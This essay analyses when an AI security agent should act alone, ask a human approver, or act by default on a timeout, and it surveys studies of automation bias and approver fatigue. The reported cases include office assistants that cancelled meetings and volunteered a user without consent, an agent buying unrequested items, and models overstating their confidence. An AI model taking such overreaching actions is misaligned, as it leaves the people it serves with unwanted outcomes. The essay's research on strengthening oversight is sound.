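With *a* = 0.95, *b* = 0.3 and *D* = $200,000, the five-minute threshold falls from 39% to about 26%. The approver misses one real attack in twenty and prevents only 70% of needless isolations. Even if this approver answered instantly, the agent should act alone above 61%. Both error rates are assumptions, and this calculation does not address how well hurried approvers perform.

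An approver's mistakes can also make asking worse than ignoring the alert. Under the same assumptions, the retailer should ignore the alert when *p* is below about 4%, ask when it is between 4% and 26%, and isolate the server when it is above 26%. If *D* is $1 million, the retailer should ask when *p* is between about 32% and 67%.

At 15 minutes and *D* = $1 million, asking this approver is never the best choice. It is best to leave the server alone below 50% and isolate it at once above that. But in the model, people isolate the server even after the attacker has spread, when isolation no longer saves anything. If they could see that it was too late and keep sales running, there would again be a range in which asking is best.

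The recommendation is very different when a model leaves out the harm caused by delay. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a junior AI agent can hand a task to a more reliable senior one. At its last step, it should do so when its confidence in its own answer falls below *q* − *γ*/*L*, where *q* is the senior's reliability, *γ* is the fixed cost of asking and *L* is the cost of an error. If the senior is right 95% of the time and asking costs 2% as much as an error, the junior should ask whenever it is less than 93% sure. This rule is reasonable when the task can wait, but on the payments server the damage grows while the approver reviews the request.

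### Temporary holds

The agent can take a small action immediately, such as blocking the unknown address, while it waits for approval to isolate the server.

Suppose this temporary hold costs $10,000 and reduces the attacker's rate of spread by 80%, so that the average time to spread rises from 29 minutes to 145. Five minutes with the hold are then as dangerous as one minute without it, and the average damage falls from $317,000 to $68,000. With a perfect approver and *D* = $200,000, holding and asking beats isolation when

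$10,000 + *p*($200,000 + $68,000) < $200,000

The threshold rises from 39% to about 71%, or from 26% to about 44% with the imperfect approver. With a perfect approver, asking with the hold is better than asking without it whenever *p* is above about 4%.

Security researchers have used delay this way for decades. *Automated Response Using System-Call Delay* (Somayaji and Forrest, 2000) describes a system that monitored each program's requests to the operating system and could delay or block them when the program behaved abnormally. *Throttling Viruses* (Williamson, 2002) applied the idea to networks. An infected machine tries to contact as many different machines as it can, while a healthy one contacts new machines slowly and often returns to those it used recently. Limiting the rate of new connections therefore slows a virus much more than it slows ordinary work. Williamson automated this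 because viruses spread far faster than people respond.

A human intruder may be harder to slow than a virus. If the attacker has another way into the server and the block slows the spread by only 20%, the threshold rises only to 42%. If the block alerts the attacker, who then spreads twice as fast, the threshold falls to 24% and the hold has made things worse. The 80% figure is therefore the assumption to test, for example by having a red team continue its attack after the block.

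The hold also has to be low-impact, which rules out blocking the server's link to the card processor.

### What should happen when nobody answers

Most approval software refuses an action if nobody responds. In Microsoft's *Approval Workflows*, a tutorial for a toolkit that controls what AI agents may do, the software denies a request that gets no response within five minutes. The example workflow in Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* cancels a risky action after a timeout. In AWS's software deployment service, an approval step fails after seven days without a response.

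Microsoft argues that an action should rarely go ahead when the reviewer doesn't respond, since an unimportant action wouldn't need a reviewer in the first place. But an action's importance doesn't determine whether wrongly taking it or failing to take it would do more harm. A company can usually send money a day late, but if the agent doesn't isolate a compromised payments server, the attacker stays connected.

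The model gives a simple rule for this choice. Suppose the deadline passes, nobody has answered, no new information has arrived and the full loss is still preventable. Containment costs *D*, while leaving the server alone costs *pL* on average. The agent should therefore act if

*p* > *D*/*L*

For the payments server, the threshold is 10% when *D* is $200,000 and 50% when *D* is $1 million. If the attacker may already have spread, *L* should include only the loss that containment can still prevent. After a ten-minute wait, that loss averages about $1.42 million, which raises the 10% threshold to 14%.

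The right default can also make asking for approval worthwhile. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a real attack and *D* is $200,000. A perfect approver has an 80% chance of answering after five minutes and otherwise never answers. The deadline is ten minutes.

| Plan | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Never isolate the server | $500,000 |
| Ask, and leave the server online if nobody answers | $203,000 |
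| Isolate at once | $200,000 |
| Ask, and isolate if nobody answers | $173,000 |

Asking is slightly worse than acting at once under the usual default, where the agent does not isolate if no one answers. It is clearly better if the agent isolates when no one answers, because the approver can still prevent a needless isolation and an unanswered call no longer keeps the agent from acting against the attacker.

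This situation seems common for an agent that raises many false alarms. At the error rates Begimher and colleagues found for their agent, if one in every 20 alerts were a real attack, only about 16% of the alerts it called attacks would be real. That is low enough to justify asking before isolating the payments server, but high enough to justify isolating it if nobody answers.

Passing the request to another person delays the default. If three people each have ten minutes to respond, an attacker has a 64% chance of spreading before the last deadline. Under the sample request, the payments server stays online while the executive on duty has time to respond, which may be reasonable with a hold in place. Someone still needs to work out a default for this server at the last stage.

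The default for the finance chief's account should depend on the time of day. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a missed acquisition would cost $5 million and a thief could steal $10 million. A wrongful lockout at 11:15 a.m. might have a 2% chance of making the company miss the deadline, so *D* would be $100,000 and the threshold 1%. At 4:30 p.m. the chance might be 60%, which would raise *D* to $3 million and the threshold to 30%. An account that should be locked by default in the morning may therefore need to stay open in the afternoon. At either time, ending the sessions first might avoid most of the problem.

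Existing tools don't always support this choice. Defensive actions awaiting approval in Microsoft's email security software time out after a week, according to Microsoft's *Review and manage remediation actions in Office 365*. A week is far too long for an attack that spreads in minutes. Google Cloud's system is more flexible. According to its *Assign actions and playbook blocks*, an unanswered manual step fails, but the person who writes the playbook decides whether the playbook then stops, skips the step or follows another branch. A SOC could put the isolation on that branch. Sophos similarly lets customers choose whether it should act when it can't reach their contacts.

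LookOut also had a default for when the user did not answer. It waited for a period that depended on how likely the user was to want help, stayed longer if the user said "hmmm", and then apologised and disappeared. Doing nothing was the right default because a user who missed an offer to open a calendar lost almost nothing.

### Office assistants that took control back

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes what went wrong when software assistants responded badly to users who didn't reply. The researchers gave the assistants to members of their own group to reschedule meetings, volunteer people for presentations and order lunch. Each assistant learned from its user's past choices when to decide alone and when to ask.

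At first, an assistant that had asked its user a question waited indefinitely for the answer. Colleagues wasted time in meeting rooms because nobody had told them whether the user was coming. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant decided for itself. That also led to serious mistakes. One assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after a timeout, and another volunteered for a presentation on behalf of Tambe, who didn't want to give it. A third delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. An assistant also cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had drawn too broad a rule from its training examples.

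When an assistant asked because it lacked information, it usually still lacked that information five minutes later, so the five-minute limit failed. Likewise, a security agent that doesn't know about a migration at 2:54 a.m. probably won't know about it at 3:04. Acting on a timeout makes sense only if waiting longer is expected to do more damage than the agent's likely mistakes.

Scerri and colleagues therefore treated the whole sequence as one decision. They write H(5)A for asking the human for five minutes and then letting the agent decide. A sequence can also include a step that gains time but does some harm, such as postponing the meeting by 15 minutes. The value of a decision at time *t* is its expected quality minus the harm caused by waiting until *t*. The software averages this value over the times when the person might answer, then chooses the sequence with the highest average.

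In one example, the user was in the office before a small meeting. On the model's own scale, deciding at once scored 14.8, waiting indefinitely scored −277, and asking before deciding scored 41.9. Postponing the meeting between asking and deciding raised the score only to 42.05. A delay like this helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate, because people who answer immediately don't need the extra time and people who never answer don't use it. Likewise, a temporary hold on the payments server does little good if the approver's phone is off all night.

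The new version ran for about seven months, served ten users at its peak and monitored nearly 700 meetings. It never repeated the serious mistakes, and it could no longer postpone the same meeting a fourth time. The researchers were among the users and judged the results themselves. A bad decision also did them far less harm than a needless isolation would do to the retailer. Still, the first version's failures are convincing because they happened to people in everyday use.

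The work also explains when a deadline is useful. If a person is equally likely to answer in every minute, the agent learns nothing from silence. If the harm from waiting also doesn't accelerate, an agent that was right to ask at the start has no reason to take control back later. At night, however, silence suggests that the approver is asleep. Suppose 80% of approvers hear the phone and answer after an average of three minutes, with exponentially distributed answer times, while 20% sleep through it. After ten minutes of silence, the chance that an answer will ever come has fallen from 80% to about 12%, so the approver is probably asleep and a deadline is useful.

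### What the model leaves out

Attackers can respond to whatever rule the company chooses. If they learn that silence means refusal, they can strike at night or flood the approvers' phones. If silence means containment, they can imitate an attack and let the agent shut down the shop. Researchers have studied related problems as games. Hammar and Stadler (2025), in *Intrusion Prevention Through Optimal Stopping*, show that as evidence builds up, a defender does best to intervene when suspicion crosses a threshold. *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023) adds an attacker who chooses when to start and when to give up, depending on how likely the defender is to intervene.

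Whoever sets the threshold has to anticipate the attacker. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) first finds the cheapest alarm settings that keep damage from the worst possible attack within a given limit, then searches for the best limit. A retailer could similarly estimate how much an intruder who knew the timeout rule could steal, instead of assuming an average intruder.

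Many companies also can't put a price on *D* or *L*. *Survivor* (2019), a system that helps computers keep running during an intrusion, assumes that companies lack accurate asset values and records of past intrusions, so it uses ratings such as "low" or "high". These are easier to supply, but they can't show whether a 25% chance of attack justifies isolation.

An approximate ratio of the costs may be enough to choose an action. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) compares resetting an attacked system, defending it and waiting. In one special case, resetting is best if it is cheap relative to a system failure, defending is best if only defending is cheap, and waiting is best if both are expensive. The retailer's timeout rule depends only on the ratio *D*/*L*. If managers believe a real theft would cost at least five times as much as isolation, the threshold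 is at most 20%.

The model's result also depends on *p*, which the agent may estimate badly. Suppose the agent reports a 50% chance of attack when the true figure is 30%. With the five-minute perfect approver and *D* = $200,000, it would isolate the server at an average cost of $200,000, when asking would have cost $155,000. This kind of error was common in *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026), which tested eight language models on predictions about hotel bookings, loans, online comments and films. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition.

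The accuracy at which models became more likely to act than ask also varied widely, from about 54% for some to above 91% for others. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini the cost of errors and let it reason longer, its share of correct choices between acting and asking rose from 65% to 87%. Most of the models were small and none of the tasks involved security, but the results are a good reason to keep the threshold in fixed rules. The SOC should also base *p* on how often similar alerts turned out to be real, rather than on the agent's stated confidence.

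Finally, the model covers only one request at a time. Horvitz noted that unwanted help does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else. When several agents need the same person, each question also delays the others. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) studied agents that share one person, who is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time. They proved that scoring each agent's request separately can't always produce the best order. In 864 simulated cases, a method that estimated how much pairs of tasks delayed each other had an average loss 18% to 31% lower than three common rules for when to ask.

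In Wang and colleagues' model, an agent can keep searching while it waits and withdraw its question if it finds the answer. The retailer's agent could do the same if the hosting team's migration notice turned up at 2:58, and the security lead would have one fewer request to read. Wang and colleagues account for the burden of each interruption and the time it takes to answer, but they assume that every answer is correct, however many questions came before. A security lead who has already handled a dozen laptop alerts that night may approve the next request without reading it properly.

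## Whether a hurried approver catches the agent's mistakes

An approval gate is worth the delay only if the approver sometimes refuses a request the agent shouldn't have made. A security lead who approves everything delays each containment by minutes and prevents no mistakes. One who refuses at random is worse, because some refusals leave an attacker connected.

### Why people approve mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine raised no alert. An approval gate can catch only wrong advice, because the approver reviews only the actions the agent proposes. If the agent wrongly decides that a payments server is fine, the approver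 never receives a request to review.

Kahn and colleagues also cite an older finding that people make more of these errors with a machine that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. This is a problem for a SOC, because approvers may stop checking an agent that has been right for months.

Expertise only partly protects reviewers from an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82% to 46%.

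Frequent requests also tire people. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with AI agents that work on people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

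The evidence on time limits is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. Half the images had a time limit. Wrong advice overturned an initially correct estimate at a rate of about 7%, with or without the limit. But under time pressure, the experts relied more on the AI, and the mistakes it led them into were larger. Rosbach and colleagues also cite earlier studies with conflicting results, and Mastrianni and colleagues mention one in which people accepted AI recommendations more often when they had more time. A ten-minute deadline may therefore be harmful mainly because it leaves no time to phone the hosting team.

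Fear of blame could lead an approver either to approve or to refuse. If the security lead refuses to isolate the server and a thief then steals its data, the log shows that a named person overruled the agent. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) cites American experiments in which lay jurors were more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting an AI's recommendation. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) studied such judgments by giving 2,000 adults stories in which a doctor accepted or rejected AI advice and the patient was harmed. But Kahn and colleagues point to research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than harmful action, so an approver might feel safer leaving the server alone.

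Some people distrust machines too much. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 computer science students tended to disagree with security recommendations when they believed an AI had written them. Kahn and colleagues' most serious example is from 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. An approver who refuses a correct request to isolate a compromised server makes the same kind of mistake.

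### What security analysts did with planted mistakes

The best evidence from security work comes from a randomised trial at Microsoft, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). In the trial, 167 professional analysts each judged whether 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious were malicious. Of these analysts, 56 saw the verdict and explanation of Microsoft's phishing agent, 52 worked without AI as a control group, and 59 got the emails in the agent's order without knowing that the agent had set it.

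The agent had judged every email in the collection correctly, so Bono planted two mistakes in each queue. One harmless email was labeled "malicious" and one malicious email was labeled "harmless", each with a plausible explanation. The analysts had no fixed time limit and took about two minutes per email, but the fastest and most accurate earned $85 instead of $35.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw it and agreed | Control group reaching the same verdict |
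|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Harmless", correct | 86% | 65% |
| "Harmless", wrong | 46% | 17% |

A "malicious" verdict is the closest match to a containment request. The analysts rejected 46% of the wrong "malicious" verdicts and 12% of the right ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. The cost model's imperfect approver looks optimistic by comparison, because it rejects 70% of wrong requests and only 5% of right ones.

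Bono concludes that the analysts weren't rubber-stamping these verdicts, since the control group made the same mistake almost as often. But each analyst saw only one wrong "malicious" verdict, so the agent could plausibly have reduced these mistakes by as much as 13 points or increased them by as much as 25. The reason for the mistakes also makes little difference to the retailer, because if an innocent migration looks as suspicious to the security lead as it does to the agent, the lead will approve the isolation even without automation bias.

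The bias is much clearer for "harmless" verdicts, where the agent's reassurance raised the share of missed attacks from 17% to 46%. A containment request can also include reassurance. For example, if the agent wrongly reports that the standby database is ready, the approver may not ask anyone to check.

Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. A verdict on an email is easier to undo than a decision to stop a shop's payments. Bono also told the analysts how often each kind of verdict was right, which a real approver rarely knows. SOC staff already worry more about relying too much on AI than about it inventing facts. Thurner and colleagues suggest comparing senior and junior analysts under time pressure, with and without a model's help. The experiment would be even more useful if it included containment requests.

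### How often people approve an agent's requests

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests altogether.

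An approval rate mixes the quality of the agent with the attention of the approver. Let *q* be the share of requests that are right, and let *a* and *b* be the shares of right and wrong requests that the approver accepts. Then

approval rate = *q* · *a* + (1 − *q*) · *b*

If 97% of the agent's requests are right and the approver judges each one perfectly, the approval rate is 97%. The rate is also 97% if only 70% of the requests are right and the approver accepts 97% of all requests without reading them. The approver stops every mistake in the first case but only about one in 33 in the second.

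Studies that count adoption as success have the same problem. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) reports on 14 months in a university SOC, where analysts overwhelmingly used an AI assistant's findings in their reports when the findings were easy to verify. The analysts may have verified them, or a clear layout may have made checking seem unnecessary.

Measuring attention separately requires knowing which requests are wrong. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

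Fatigue is the obvious explanation for that decline, but people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach a fiftieth request. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a retailer's security lead. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automatic check called auto mode that blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, 13.6% is a very low catch rate for commands chosen to be clearly dangerous.

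Users in Anthropic's data reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work. Some of them probably just wanted something different, but the rejections suggest that people read a plan more carefully than a command that comes after dozens of others. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* also reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong.

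### Testing an approver with a drill

A SOC can run the same kind of test on its own approvers. Suppose the retailer sends its security lead 40 realistic requests over several months, of which 10 are deliberately wrong, with these results:

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right requests | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Wrong requests | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The approver catches 6 of the agent's 10 mistakes (60%) and wrongly refuses 3 of its 30 correct actions (10%). Neither rate can be calculated from the overall approval rate of 31 out of 40 alone.

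The security lead is clearly paying attention. Someone who refused nine of the 40 requests at random would catch about two of the wrong ones on average, and six or more only about once in 300 drills. But ten wrong requests are too few for a precise estimate, and the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%.

At these two rates, how often a refusal is right depends on how often the real agent is wrong. If the agent makes 200 requests and 10 are wrong, the security lead would catch 6 mistakes but also refuse 19 correct requests, so only about a quarter of the refusals would be right. If the agent raised so many false alarms that only 16% of its requests were right, almost all the refusals would be right. A SOC with a very accurate agent should therefore probably respond to a refusal by taking the smaller step and getting a quick second opinion, instead of leaving the server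 connected and closing the request.

The planted mistakes need to resemble the agent's real ones, and the approver must be able to discover them. If no available evidence could reveal a mistake, the drill would measure luck. For example, a request might describe a migration as a theft, which the approver could discover by calling the hosting team. The drill must also be harmless, as in Anthropic's study, where approving the dangerous text never ran a dangerous command. Someone outside the drill should be ready to stop the drill if a real attack begins.

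### Ways to catch more mistakes

The usual remedy for fatigue is to send fewer requests, and the decline in Anthropic's study supports it, but it may not be enough by itself. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

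People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the agent's extra actions and let through 94.1% of the necessary ones, taking about eight seconds per decision. Another group first wrote rules about what the agent could always do, could never do or had to ask about. These rules cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but this group approved 67% of the extra actions that reached them, compared with 40% in the first group.

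Part of that gap exists because the rules had already blocked some actions that people would have refused. But if those automatic blocks count as refusals and the automatic permissions as approvals, the second group still let through 60%. Yan also recruited some of the second group later, so the groups may have differed from the start. Perhaps people who had written rules assumed that any action that still reached them was reasonable. An approver at the retailer could assume the same about a request that has passed the gate's fixed rules.

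Requiring approvers to give a reason is meant to make it harder to approve without thinking. The most similar methods that have been tested make people wait or make their own decision first. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to decide before seeing it. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people whose trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds after seeing its recommendation. The pause made them rely on the AI more appropriately and improved their accuracy. However, Singh and colleagues warn that delayed recommendations may lead experienced analysts to ignore good advice.

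Requiring the approver to type a reason has less direct evidence behind it, and a tired approver can type "looks bad" as easily as press a button. Requiring a fact that the agent didn't supply, such as "hosting team confirmed no migration, 2:59", would probably work better.

A second approver can catch mistakes that the first one misses. If two people each catch 60% of wrong requests and refuse 10% of right ones, independently of each other, and either can refuse a request, together they catch 84% of wrong requests and refuse 19% of right ones. But two people who read the same misleading summary aren't independent. In the virtual-reality drone experiment of *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025), the majority vote of eight people was right only 42.6% of the time, worse than chance, when the AI misled them under a high workload.

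Anthropic's study suggests that a person and a second machine can also miss the same mistakes. Testers caught 13.6% of all the dangerous commands, but only six, or about 5%, of the 116 that auto mode missed. Most of what they caught, the software would have caught anyway. The retailer should therefore give its two approvers different jobs, with the security lead checking the evidence of an attack and the system owner finding out about planned work.

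Independent evidence is probably the most important of these remedies, because an agent's explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions, and much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone.

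In Anthropic's auto mode, the checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's own explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. Anthropic found that including the explanations and the tools' results made the check less accurate. A human approver needs more context, but can get it from the asset register or a phone call instead of the agent's summary.

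People also need to know which evidence would show whether the agent is wrong. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected an agent's code, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although how often they found defects varied a lot. An approver could likewise spend eight minutes reading network logs that look the same whether data is being stolen or migrated, and believe they had checked thoroughly.

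Drills with planted mistakes may improve approvers as well as measure them, because they would break up the long run of correct recommendations that makes people complacent. Kahn and colleagues' experiment offers some indirect support for training. Participants identified a military target, received advice and could then change their answer. The 236 cadets from the US military academy at West Point showed less automation bias than a comparable group from the general public. Cadets may differ from other people in many ways besides their training, so a SOC would have to check whether its approvers' catch rate rises from one drill to the next.

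### Whether approval can scale

Several technology companies have concluded that human approval doesn't work for large numbers of agents. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports that Eric Brandwine of Amazon Security argues it fails quickly because people stop paying attention. Witts (2026), *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try*, reports that Google Cloud's chief operating officer told a conference in March that a person in the loop is "just too slow" for many defences against AI-run attacks. SiliconANGLE (2026) says any approach that depends on human approval is "doomed to failure" and will fail when a company tries to scale it up, if not before.

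The arithmetic supports the case against human review of every action when every agent asks about routine work. If 1,000 agents each send one request a day and each request takes two minutes to review, the reviews take 33 hours a day, and doubling the number of agents doubles that time. An executive at the network company Extreme Networks argues in TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI* that people should review outcomes instead of individual actions. TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep* describes a proposal to have separate agents review the work and choose what a person needs to see. The arithmetic holds even though many of the companies making this case sell agents or the computing power that runs them.

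Supporters of approval reply that rare, high-impact decisions differ from constant prompts. Security leaders at the Black Hat conference in August recommended automating reversible, high-volume defensive tasks while keeping human approval for high-risk actions, according to IANS Research's *Black Hat* (2026). Anthropic, whose figures the critics quote, also advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The number of requests to isolate the payments server depends mainly on how often that server looks compromised, so it needn't grow as the retailer adds agents elsewhere.

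Some evidence suggests that people show less automation bias when the decision is part of their own job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Many of the studies that found it used online workers with no stake in the task, while studies of experts doing their usual work found much weaker bias or none. The radiologists are an important exception.

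High stakes alone may not make people more careful. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake took longer but deferred to wrong AI advice more often, although that increase was only a trend. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), how closely software practitioners watched an agent depended on how risky the task felt, but also on how much they trusted the agent and how tired they were. An approver who gets one request every few months will be less worn down by prompts but may be out of practice.

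A randomised drill could test which side is right. Researchers would send the same planted requests about critical systems, with the same ten-minute deadline, to two groups of real approvers. One group would receive almost no other requests, while the other would also handle dozens of routine ones each night. If the first group caught 60% of the mistakes and the second 20%, the supporters would be right that approvers catch more mistakes when requests are rare, and SOCs should protect approvers from routine prompts. If both groups caught only 20%, the critics' conclusion would apply even to critical systems such as the payments server.

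About 25 approvers per group, each sent one planted mistake, would usually be enough to detect a gap that large. Few companies have 50 approvers for critical systems, so several would have to combine results from their drills. The researchers should also count how often approvers wrongly refuse requests. They should run an automatic check on the same requests too, because waiting for a human is only worthwhile if they catch mistakes the software misses.
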